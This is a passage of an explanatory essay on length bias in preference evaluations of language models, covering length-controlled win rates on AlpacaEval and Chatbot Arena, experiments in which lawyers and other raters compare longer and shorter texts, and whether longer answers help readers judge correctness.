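Even after accounting for which model wrote an answer, length can still vary with content. A model can write a short answer because it refuses the request, and lose because of the refusal. It can also write a longer answer than usual because the answer covers a complication that its rival missed. Zilinskas and colleagues list refusals and correctness among the factors that vary with length but that their formula does not measure.

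Formatting causes a similar difficulty because longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists. Bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the formula included only formatting, and 11.0% higher odds when it also included length and language. When features usually appear together, the estimated effect of each one depends on which others the formula includes.

The raw Compar:IA ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks of what models can do. The fully adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.64, though one might expect the correlation to rise if adjusting for presentation removed only bias. The difference could be due to chance, and such benchmarks don't measure everything that makes an answer good, but the result doesn't support the idea that the adjustment uncovers a model's true quality.

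In these records, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time for all reasons combined. That rate is an upper limit on the rater shortcut, choosing an answer for its length alone, only if the longer answers were at least as good on average as the shorter ones. If many of WebGPT's long answers rambled, raters could have had a strong preference for length that the poor content partly canceled. Finding out requires experiments that vary length while holding content fixed, which Zilinskas and colleagues call for.

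## Length-controlled win rates

Without such an experiment, researchers can still estimate how much of a model's advantage is associated with longer answers. They take recorded comparisons and fit a formula that has one term for the model and another for length. The length-controlled win rate is how often the formula predicts the model would win if both answers were equally long.

Stiennon and colleagues needed a length-controlled win rate because their model's summaries of Reddit posts were longer than the posters' own. They had tried to limit the problem by using only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Raters still preferred longer summaries within that range, and the model learned to write them.

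They fitted their human comparisons with a logistic regression, which here amounts to the Bradley-Terry formula with an added term for length. Its inputs were the identities of the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. This logarithm is 0 when the lengths are equal, so setting it to 0 gives the predicted win rate at equal length. Controlling for length lowered their largest model's win rate against the posters' own summaries from about 70% to about 65%. They also estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between this model and a model of the same size trained only to imitate.

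Google researchers later used a similar adjustment to compare RLHF with training on an LLM judge's preferences, known as RLAIF. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, fitted a separate regression for each pair of policies, with the ratio of the two lengths as the input, and predicted the win rate at a ratio of 1. Human raters made all the comparisons in this table:

| Comparison | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
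|---|---|---|
| Stiennon: RLHF against posters' summaries | about 70% | about 65% |
| Lee: RLHF against starting model, summaries | 73% | 61% |
| Lee: RLAIF against starting model, summaries | 71% | 59% |
| Lee: RLHF against starting model, helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |
| Lee: RLAIF against starting model, helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |

In summarization, controlling for length cut the RLHF model's margin above a 50% win rate by about half, from 23 percentage points to 11. In dialogue, the margin fell by about a fifth. Raters still preferred the trained models after the adjustment, which is fairly good evidence that training improved something besides length.

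When Lee and colleagues trained on a third dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, they found no meaningful improvement over the starting model after correcting for length. When raters judged whether replies were harmless, the correction raised the trained model's harmless rate slightly, from 76% to 78%. They call their method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference.

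### Five more words or one more fact

Even a perfectly fitted regression would not show why raters preferred the longer summaries. In Lee and colleagues' study, the RLHF summaries averaged 161 characters and the starting model's averaged 132. The difference is about five words, which is enough to add another fact.

Stiennon and colleagues include summaries of a post by a man who wants tips for a date at the beach. The imitation-trained model's summary has 25 words and the RLHF model's has 28. The RLHF summary adds that this is his first date ever, that it is tomorrow and that they will cycle there. It ends "I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks!", where "Thanks!" adds no information. A regression that uses only the two lengths can't distinguish the added details about the date from the uninformative "Thanks!"

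The same problem appears in their work on news articles, where raters scored summaries from 1 to 7. The first three sentences of an article scored 6.23 on average, compared with 5.54 for the news site's published highlights, but they were also about 50% longer. A regression predicted that they would score 5.68 if they were as short as the highlights, so length seemed to account for 0.55 of the 0.69-point gap.

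Stiennon and colleagues then read some of the judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the highlights. Thirteen of those 20 sets of highlights left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. Excluding the 20 cases would have raised the highlights' relative score by about 0.5 points.

Removing one side's worst defeats always makes that side look better, so the 0.5 probably overestimates the effect of these faults. But length and faulty content cannot separately explain 0.55 and 0.5 points of a 0.69-point gap, so the regression had probably attributed to length some of the harm done by missing facts.

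Their estimates for individual models are consistent with this. An extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.3 points for summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT model that had not been trained on summaries, and 1.28 points for summaries from a smaller RLHF model. The average lengths were similar, at 142 and 166 characters. If raters simply rewarded length, extra text should have been worth about the same from either model. These estimates are rough, because few of either model's summaries differed from its average length by as much as 100 characters.

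### The AlpacaEval formula

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge replaces the human raters. A model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge assigns to preferring its answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to know what that win rate would be if the answers were as long as the baseline's. They predict the result for model m against baseline b on instruction x as

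P(m beats b) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(D / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the same function that turns a lead into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the advantage that the model has whatever the instruction and whatever the length of its answer.

In the length term, D is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. Dividing D by s expresses the gap in standard deviations, and tanh then limits the result to between −1 and 1. A gap of half a standard deviation becomes 0.46, a gap of one becomes 0.76 and a gap of two becomes 0.96, so each further increase in length has less effect. The coefficient φ sets how much length matters, and the regression estimates it separately for each model.

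The instruction term accounts for the baseline handling some requests better than others. γ_x measures how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how strongly the model's chances of winning depend on that difficulty. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x from all the models and then keep it fixed, so that adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores.

To control for length, they fit the whole formula, replace the length term with zero and average the remaining predictions over all 805 instructions:

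controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

Suppose two models are equally good, so the model and instruction terms are both zero, but one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation and φ is 0.6. The length term is 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, and logistic(0.46) is about 0.61, so that model's raw win rate is 61%. Removing the length term gives logistic(0), a controlled win rate of 50%. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the raw win rate in this example could not rise above 65%, however long the answers were.

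The regression estimates φ by comparing results across instructions. If a model wins more often on the instructions where its answer is especially long compared with the baseline's, φ is positive. If its answers were always longer by the same amount, the length term would be constant, and the regression could not separate it from the model term.

### What the adjustment changed

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by changing only the prompt. They told each model either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information.

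| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

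A verbose Claude 2.1 beat a concise GPT-4 Turbo on the raw score but was well behind it on the controlled score. The prompt still made some difference after the adjustment, especially for Claude 2.1. That might mean that the concise answers left out useful content or that the formula removed too little of the effect of length.

Adjusting for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters favor longer answers too, and the arena ranking did not yet adjust for length, so one might have expected the adjustment to lower the correlation.

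One explanation for the higher correlation is that GPT-4 gave length much more weight than voters did. Suppose each additional unit of length is worth g points to GPT-4 and v points to voters. Removing the effect of length changes GPT-4's figure from g to 0, which is closer to v only if v is less than half of g. By this simple reasoning, the higher correlation suggests that voters gave length less than half as much weight as GPT-4 did. They may still have given it some weight, and a partial adjustment might have matched their ranking even better.

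The "half" is a rough estimate. With only 38 models, the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, and the leaderboard included models whose training had probably made their answers longer.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar adjustment for its human votes later in 2024. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the length feature for answers A and B is

normalize( (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B) )

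Dividing the difference in two answers' lengths by their total length makes the same gap count for more between short answers. Before normalization, a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The Bradley-Terry regression includes similar features for headers, bold text and lists. It estimates a coefficient for each feature alongside the models' strengths, and the leaderboard ranks the models by strength alone.

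Length was the dominant style factor, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of the normalized feature is one standard deviation, a length advantage of that size raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the formula left out length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with longer answers.

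The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS presented this as a way to separate style from substance, but warned that length and substance may be correlated. Its example was a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The regression would attribute some of that accuracy to style.

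Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an outside tracker, lists the style-controlled text ranking of October 2026 as the default view. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the default search ranking went back to the formula without style control in August 2025, because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat.

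In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases in a new batch of votes. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Correcting for screen position is easier to defend than correcting for length, because position has nothing to do with how good an answer is, while length often does.

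### Useful detail also takes space

The main objection to length control is that it discounts useful detail along with padding. If raters prefer the detailed answer about freezing milk to the terse one because it prevents a burst bottle, a regression can still attribute that preference to its 21 extra words. Setting the length term to zero then estimates the preference for an answer that gives the same advice without those words, which may not be possible to write.

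Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable "mediator", a route by which the choice of model affects the judge's decision. That suits padding, where the judge prefers an answer because it has more words. But when the judge prefers a longer answer for its useful advice, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of the advice. Dubois and colleagues list as one limitation their assumption that one wants to compare the answers as if they were equally long.

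Hu and colleagues base their criticism on their split of quality into desirability and information mass, the part that usually grows with length. If length wins comparisons mainly by adding information, a length-controlled win rate mostly takes away credit for information. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions within different word limits and scored the results against its usual answers, which averaged 364 words:

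| Average length | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 words | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 words | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 words | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 words | 67.0% | 36.2% |

As answers grew from 146 to 708 words, the raw score rose by 50 points and the controlled score by about 10. Whether the difference of roughly 40 points was bias depends on whether the extra words were useful, which neither score measures. The last row also looks odd, because the raw score fell by 4 points but the controlled score fell by 18. When nearly every answer is much longer than the baseline's, few comparisons are near equal length, so the prediction for equal length is probably unreliable.

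Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, avoids the prediction by changing the reference answer. GPT-4 wrote five sets of references, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words, and each test answer is compared with a reference from its own length range. Hu and colleagues then asked 25 technology professionals and researchers with expertise in language models to judge the same comparisons that GPT-4 judged. GPT-4 also wrote the test answers, using three prompts. One asked for brevity, one for detail, and a "quality enhancement" prompt asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical.

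| Prompt | People, usual reference | GPT-4, raw | GPT-4, controlled | People, matched reference | GPT-4, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With matched references, GPT-4's result was within about a point of the human result each time. Its length-controlled score was up to 24 points from the human result with the usual reference. Hu and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the length-controlled score is inherently flawed.

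That comparison is unfair to the controlled score, which is meant to predict the result at equal length. The human results with matched references are a better test, and the controlled score was closer to them than the raw score was for all three prompts. Hu and colleagues repeated the check with answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. Across all three models, the controlled score was closer in six of nine cases, but it overrated the concise answers from Llama and Qwen by 18 and 22 points.

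The quality enhancement prompt provides the best evidence for the objection. People preferred its answers 59% of the time even against references of similar length, so the prompt had improved something besides length. Yet its length-controlled score was 49%, which showed no improvement.

The first two columns of the human check also complicate the explanation for the higher correlation with Chatbot Arena. Switching from the concise prompt to the detailed one raised the win rate by 51 points with human judges and by 50 with GPT-4 as the judge, although both may have been responding to the added content rather than the length. Unlike most arena voters, the human judges were specialists judging answers to other people's questions.

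AdapAlpaca's length ranges are wide enough that a 60-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference, which may partly explain why concise answers still lost most of their matched comparisons. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing to a word limit can change the quality of the reference, and that GPT-4 both writes the references and judges the comparisons.

Matching also doesn't account for whether an answer should have been that long. In one of their examples, where the task is to decide whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. With a reference of matched length, people and GPT-4 agreed, but both answers were far longer than the question needed.

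Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to estimate how much of the benefit of preference training comes from length. They compared three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model before and after DPO, which lengthened the largest model's answers from 184 words to 267. With GPT-4 as the judge, that model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual reference answers and 7.0 points against reference answers of matched length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points.

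By that measure, between a sixth and a third of the gain disappeared when the references matched in length. The win rates were all below 20%, where percentage points understate differences in strength. When the win rates are converted to Bradley-Terry points, the share rises to between a third and just under a half. As with the regressions, this share includes any gain from useful content that made the answers longer.

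### The argument from gaming

Defenders of length control can argue that a benchmark needs it even if it removes some useful detail. AlpacaEval did not originally adjust for length because its developers found that people had biases similar to the judge's on the data they analyzed. Dubois and colleagues say this became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, since developers could exploit the judge's biases more than they could probably exploit people's. A benchmark should not give GPT-4 Turbo another 14 points for one added sentence in the prompt.

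As expected from this argument, open-source models trained with RLHF lost the most places on the leaderboard. One model based on Mistral, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight places, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140, rose 20. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length. This need not have been deliberate, because ordinary preference training also makes answers longer.

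The adjustment can be gamed. A developer can cut almost every answer to a few characters, leaving intact only the best of those that are about as long as the baseline's. The short answers lose and the intact ones win, so the regression predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value, which reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%. A simpler method, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, was much easier to exploit. The same trick raised its score by about 41 points.

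Preventing gaming is an equally good reason to control for length whether the judge rewards padding or detail, so it doesn't show that the difference between the raw and controlled scores measures bias. Meta's tuned Llama 4 Maverick ranked high under style control, which suggests that developers can still exploit other features when length is controlled.

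## Experiments in which raters compare longer and shorter answers

A regression estimates how raters would have chosen if the answers had been different lengths, while an experiment can change the lengths and ask the raters again. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practicing lawyers, who compared pairs of legal documents. The lawyers preferred the better document, which was almost always also the longer one, 70.3% of the time. When the researchers replaced the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the better one, the lawyers preferred the better one only 43.7% of the time.

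The experiment used no reward model, so the drop must come from the lawyers' judgment or from the documents. It is harder to tell which, because the new documents had other additions besides extra words.

### Reversing which document is longer

The 30 tasks come from a private collection compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company. They include revising a contract clause in a client's favor and drafting counterarguments to a brief. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels of quality, which the researchers called excellent, good and intermediate. The researchers set the level by prompting the model for that degree of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience made 1,530 comparisons and chose the higher-level document 66.9% of the time.

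The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of those pairs, and an excellent document was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. Some evidence suggests that the levels differed in more than length. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 comparisons, though it could have been responding to length as well.

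For the follow-up, 12 of the lawyers returned to pairs that they had already judged. Yang and colleagues kept each excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

T = 2w_E − w_B

where w_E is the length of the excellent document and w_B is the original length of the weaker one. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the intermediate one had 1,000, the new intermediate document would need 3,000. It goes from 1,000 words shorter to 1,000 words longer. The researchers kept the same quality prompt, added the word count, and accepted the first complete document that came within 5% of the target and was longer than the excellent one.

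| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent wins, original lengths | Excellent wins, lengths reversed | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent or intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent or good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

The same lawyer judged both versions of each pair, so differences between strict and lenient lawyers can't explain the drop. Carelessness the second time can't explain it either, because random choices would pull the win rate toward 50%, not below it. With only 12 lawyers, though, 43.7% may not be reliably different from 50%.

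### How much of the preference went with length

Yang and colleagues split the lawyers' preference into two parts. L is the part that goes with length, and Q is everything else that made the excellent document more attractive. Originally, both parts favored the excellent document. After the reversal, length worked against it:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2L, and adding them leaves 1 + 2Q. So

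L = (0.703 − 0.437) / 2 = 0.133

Q = (0.703 + 0.437) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.070

The excellent document's original lead over an even split was 20.3 percentage points. The model predicts that it would have won 57% of the time if the two documents had been equally long, so length accounts for 13.3 points of the lead, or about 66%, and everything else accounts for 7.0. The same calculation in Bradley-Terry points gives a share of 65%.

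The 95% interval for L runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points and the one for Q from 0.7 to 13.2, so length could account for anywhere from 44% to 94% of the lead. These intervals allow for differences between lawyers but not for similarities between judgments on the same task, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

An L of 13.3 points means that between two documents equal in everything else, the longer one would win about 63% of the time. That is a stronger preference than the 55.7% in the WebGPT comparisons, where content could favor the shorter answer. However, legal memos are very different from answers about freezing milk, and lawyers may have particular reasons to want more text.

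### Why L is not simply bias

The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the reversal leaves Q unchanged.

The second half of that assumption is doubtful. In a typical pair, the new intermediate document was about three times as long as the old one. A model that has to write three times as much will probably add both useful analysis and padding. If the analysis matters more, the new document is better, Q shrinks, and the calculation wrongly counts the improvement as an effect of length. If the padding matters more, Q grows and the calculation understates the effect of length.

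As a rough calculation, suppose the rewriting improved the weaker documents enough to take 5 points off Q. L would then be (26.7 − 5)/2, or about 10.8 points, and length's share of the original lead would fall from 66% to 53%. If the rewriting made the documents worse by the same amount, length's share would rise to 78%.

For L to be zero, the new "intermediate" documents would have to be slightly better than the excellent ones, or at least as good if the true split was even and the 43.7% was due to chance. That seems unlikely because their prompt asked for mediocre analysis. But it is possible, since completeness was one of the six qualities that separated the levels, and a 3,000-word memo has room for points that a 2,000-word memo leaves out.

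Yang and colleagues therefore decline to call L a length bias. Good legal work often means noticing edge cases and reasoning through them, which takes space. They also warn that generating a new document and selecting it for its word count may have changed its quality in other ways. One way to check would be to have Claude write a new intermediate document at the original length. If the excellent document's win rate stayed near 70%, neither the rewriting nor the second round of judging would explain the drop.

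The reversal is also not fully symmetric, because the longer document was twice as long as the shorter one before it (2,000 words against 1,000) but only one and a half times as long after it (3,000 against 2,000). If lawyers notice proportions more than word counts, length helped the excellent document more before the reversal than it hurt it afterward, and length accounted for more than 66% of the original lead.

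### Two minutes per comparison

The lawyers spent a median of 1.92 minutes on each comparison. In the main study, each lawyer compared three documents per task, in three pairs, so a task took about six minutes. The typical gaps and ratios in length suggest that the three documents had roughly 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 words. Reading all three at 250 words per minute would take about 18 minutes.

So the lawyers probably skimmed, as the rater-shortcut explanation predicts. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the speed may come from rules of thumb such as favoring the longer document. But an experienced lawyer can learn a lot from skimming a memo, including whether it covers the issues that matter.

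For half of their tasks, the lawyers scored documents against a checklist that legal experts had written. This took longer, with a median of 4.73 minutes per document. With the checklist, the higher-level document, which was nearly always the longer one, scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. That is close to the 57% the symmetric model predicts for direct comparisons at equal length.

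A checklist may stop lawyers from rewarding quality as well as length. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the checklists may have missed much of what made the excellent documents better. Yang and colleagues also point out that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one on its own.

### A longer document wins, but a much longer one wins no more often

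If lawyers valued each extra word, a bigger gap in length should have produced a stronger preference. It didn't. Yang and colleagues divided the original comparisons into four groups by the gap in word count:

| Gap in words | Higher-level document wins |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

They found no evidence of a trend (p = 0.206) and suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. The evidence is indirect because length and quality rise together in these original comparisons. A 500-word gap also means something different for a short email than for a long memo.

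If raters do choose this way, a standard reward model can't reproduce their choices exactly. For example, raters might prefer a 2,000-word memo to an equally good 1,000-word one 64% of the time, and a 3,000-word memo to the 2,000-word one at the same rate. In a Bradley-Terry model, each of these preferences corresponds to a score difference of about 0.575. The differences add up, so the 3,000-word memo must score 1.15 higher than the 1,000-word one, which predicts a 76% win rate. The raters would still choose it only 64% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices has to overestimate the effect of large length gaps, underestimate the effect of small ones, or both. If it overestimated the effect of large gaps, it would overvalue length even though every label was a sincere choice.

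In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, people's preference for the longer answer grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words, then weakened. When the difference was 40 to 100 words, LLM judges picked the longer answer about 60% of the time, and people picked it slightly more often. The researchers suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, because the models were not very good at many of the languages. They did not vary the length themselves, so the preference may have weakened more because the text was bad than because readers got tired.

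*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* compares clinicians' replies, which averaged 254 characters, with AI replies, which averaged 1,471. Satisfaction averaged 3.96 for the AI replies and 3.05 for the clinicians'. Longer clinician replies were associated with higher satisfaction, but the association was less than half as strong among AI replies and not statistically significant. An extra sentence can make a curt reply helpful but probably adds little to a long one. This study didn't match the content of the replies either, so longer clinician replies may have scored higher because they answered more of the question.

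### Too short or wrong?

Researchers can also make the longer answer clearly worse, rather than hold quality constant, and see whether raters still choose it. Wu and Aji (2023) did this in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers, some with factual errors, some with grammatical mistakes and some that were too short. Crowd workers, experts and LLM judges then compared the answers.

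Overall, answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. By almost any standard of quality, the short answers should have rated higher. A reader can ask a follow-up question if an answer about freezing milk is too short, but may end up with spoiled milk if it is false.

Raters could have produced this result without preferring length itself, though. A rater who doesn't notice an error sees one full answer and one thin answer, and reasonably picks the full one. The short answers were also flawed by design, so they may have left out things that readers needed. The experiment does show that looking complete can help a full-length answer more than its errors hurt it.

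Wu and Aji suggested having raters judge accuracy separately from other qualities, so that fluency and completeness couldn't make up for inaccuracy. This improved the LLM judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. Perhaps this was more because the crowd workers couldn't check accuracy than because they overlooked it.

### The same writer at different lengths

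In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants rated pairs of answers that the same model had written at the same point in a conversation, so differences between models could not explain why one answer was rated higher. An increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with a rating 1.84 points higher. In the opening turn, where the answers came from different models, the increase was 5.56 points after a regression adjusted for which model wrote each answer.

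The smaller figure may be closer to the effect of length alone, though the two answers could still differ in content. In these pairs, raters also tended to give higher ratings to more relevant and coherent answers, and lower ratings to answers with refusals or disclaimers.

Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *EmPO*, changed the length of replies themselves. They were training a language model to reply more empathetically and worried that raters would favor longer replies, so they included two versions of the model without this training. One wrote freely, and its replies averaged 152 characters. They told the other to be brief and limited it to a small number of tokens, and its replies averaged 75 characters. The raters all had an education in psychology or social work, and three of them scored each reply from 0 to 100 for qualities such as understanding the other person's emotions.

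The raters "overwhelmingly preferred" the free version. Sotolar and colleagues treat this as the familiar preference for longer replies, but 75 characters is about one short sentence. Someone who has just described a bereavement may well want more, and a second sentence can give room to show more understanding. Length was clearly not the only factor, because the model they trained for empathy averaged 63 characters and still scored at least as high as the 75-character version on most dimensions.

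A small test in *WangchanLion and WangchanX MRC Eval* (2024) has the same weakness, but worse. Ten people compared short and long answers to 50 questions in Thai. The short answers were reference answers from a reading-comprehension dataset, and a model wrote the long ones. The long answer won 31 times and the short one 12 times, with 7 ties. The paper concludes that people prefer longer answers. However, a reference answer in this kind of dataset is often just a name or a phrase, so all three explanations predict the same choice, as they do for the detailed and terse milk answers.

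Researchers can also start with two answers of very different length and then remove the difference in length. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) used 50 questions from newspaper columns such as *Dear Abby* and *The Ethicist*. Each participant saw one question with the columnist's published answer and an answer from ChatGPT, without being told who wrote which. ChatGPT's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142. The 404 participants clearly favored ChatGPT's answers and found them more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful.

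The researchers then repeated the survey with 401 people and told ChatGPT to stay under the columnist's word count. Its answers averaged 143 words, and people still preferred them. Judging by the reported test statistics, about 73% of participants called ChatGPT's answer better in the second survey, down from between 77% and 80% in the first. Halving the length removed perhaps a fifth of ChatGPT's margin above 50%.

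That one-fifth is much less than the two-thirds in the lawyers' experiment, but the two shares measure different things. Howe and colleagues made the lengths equal rather than reversing them. ChatGPT also had advantages that didn't depend on length, whereas the prompts in the lawyers' experiment created only modest differences between the documents. The one-fifth is a rough estimate because different people took part in each survey, and it includes the effect of any useful advice ChatGPT left out to stay within the limit.

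None of these experiments added text that had no content. The closest case is an example in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), where annotators preferred an answer that made two points and then paraphrased them over one that made the same two points without repetition. This is a single example, reported without a count, and in the paper's main data the chosen and rejected answers had the same average length. The researchers caution that the equal averages do not mean people are indifferent to length in general.

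### When people preferred the shorter text

Raters do not always welcome useful information. In *Towards Self-Contained Answers* (2024), crowd workers chose between an original answer and rewritten versions that explained the people, places and concepts it mentioned. One version put the explanations in the text, and another ended by offering to answer more questions. The added background was accurate, so the longer answers were more informative.

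Many workers chose the original anyway, mostly because it was short and uncluttered. One wrote, "I don't think the recipient would want any more particular information". Others chose the version with explanations because they valued the extra detail. Both groups seem to have judged the content, but they disagreed about whether the reader needed the explanations. An average over both groups would show a weak preference about length, even though individual workers had clear preferences.

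The experiment with the tightest control over quality, which used student essays rather than AI answers, found an overall preference for shorter texts. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, started with essays that German and Swiss students had written in English in 30 minutes. Two trained raters from the organization that runs the TOEFL, an English test, had scored each essay from 0 to 5. The researchers kept only essays on which both raters agreed, then picked five short, five medium and five long ones at each of three scores, so that length was unrelated to the official score.

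Eighty-four trainee teachers then scored nine essays each, one for every combination of length and quality. They used the same scoring guide as the professionals.

| Professional score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| Average | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees scored short essays higher than long ones, especially when the essays were poor. A long, poor essay has more mistakes than a short one, and Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that new teachers may think of writing in a foreign language mainly as avoiding mistakes.

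The professionals may themselves have rewarded length when scoring, which would weaken the control. If so, a short essay had to be better in other ways than a long one to earn a 4, and trainees who ignored length would score the short essays higher. The experiment therefore shows that the trainees valued length less than the professionals did, but not that they undervalued it. The selected essays were also unusual. Of the 1,308 essays in the pool, only 22 were short with a score of 4, and only 15 were long with a score of 2.

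Matching AI answers by quality score has the same problem. If the people or models that supply the scores favor length, a short answer has to be better in other ways to get the same score as a long one, so the short answers in matched pairs will look better.

### Does expertise make raters less fond of length?

Expertise apparently does not reduce the preference for length by much. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study had at least three years of experience, and most of their preference was still associated with length. Among the essay raters, the professionals were the ones who rewarded length. In a separate analysis of about 2,400 essays, Fleckenstein and colleagues found that the students' English proficiency and background explained 38% of the variance in the professional raters' scores. Adding essay length raised this to 62%. They also cite two earlier studies that compared experienced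 and novice raters directly, and in both, the link between length and score was slightly stronger for the experienced raters.

Experts may have learned that length is a good clue to a writer's skill. A student who can write 400 words of English in half an hour is probably more fluent than one who manages 200, and Fleckenstein and colleagues think the experts' regard for length is at least partly justified in a timed test. They doubt that it would be justified for emails, where readers expect writers to get to the point. Length is a useful clue only when writing more takes some skill or effort, as it does for students, but a language model can add a thousand words whether or not they add any information.

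## Whether longer answers help readers judge correctness

A preference for longer answers could make sense if those answers left readers better informed. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that a full glass bottle of milk is safe to freeze. Extra text helps if it gives the reader a reason to doubt this, but does harm if it only makes the mistake more convincing. To test this, researchers can ask people whether an AI's answer is correct and measure how often their judgments are right.

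Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The same answer at three lengths

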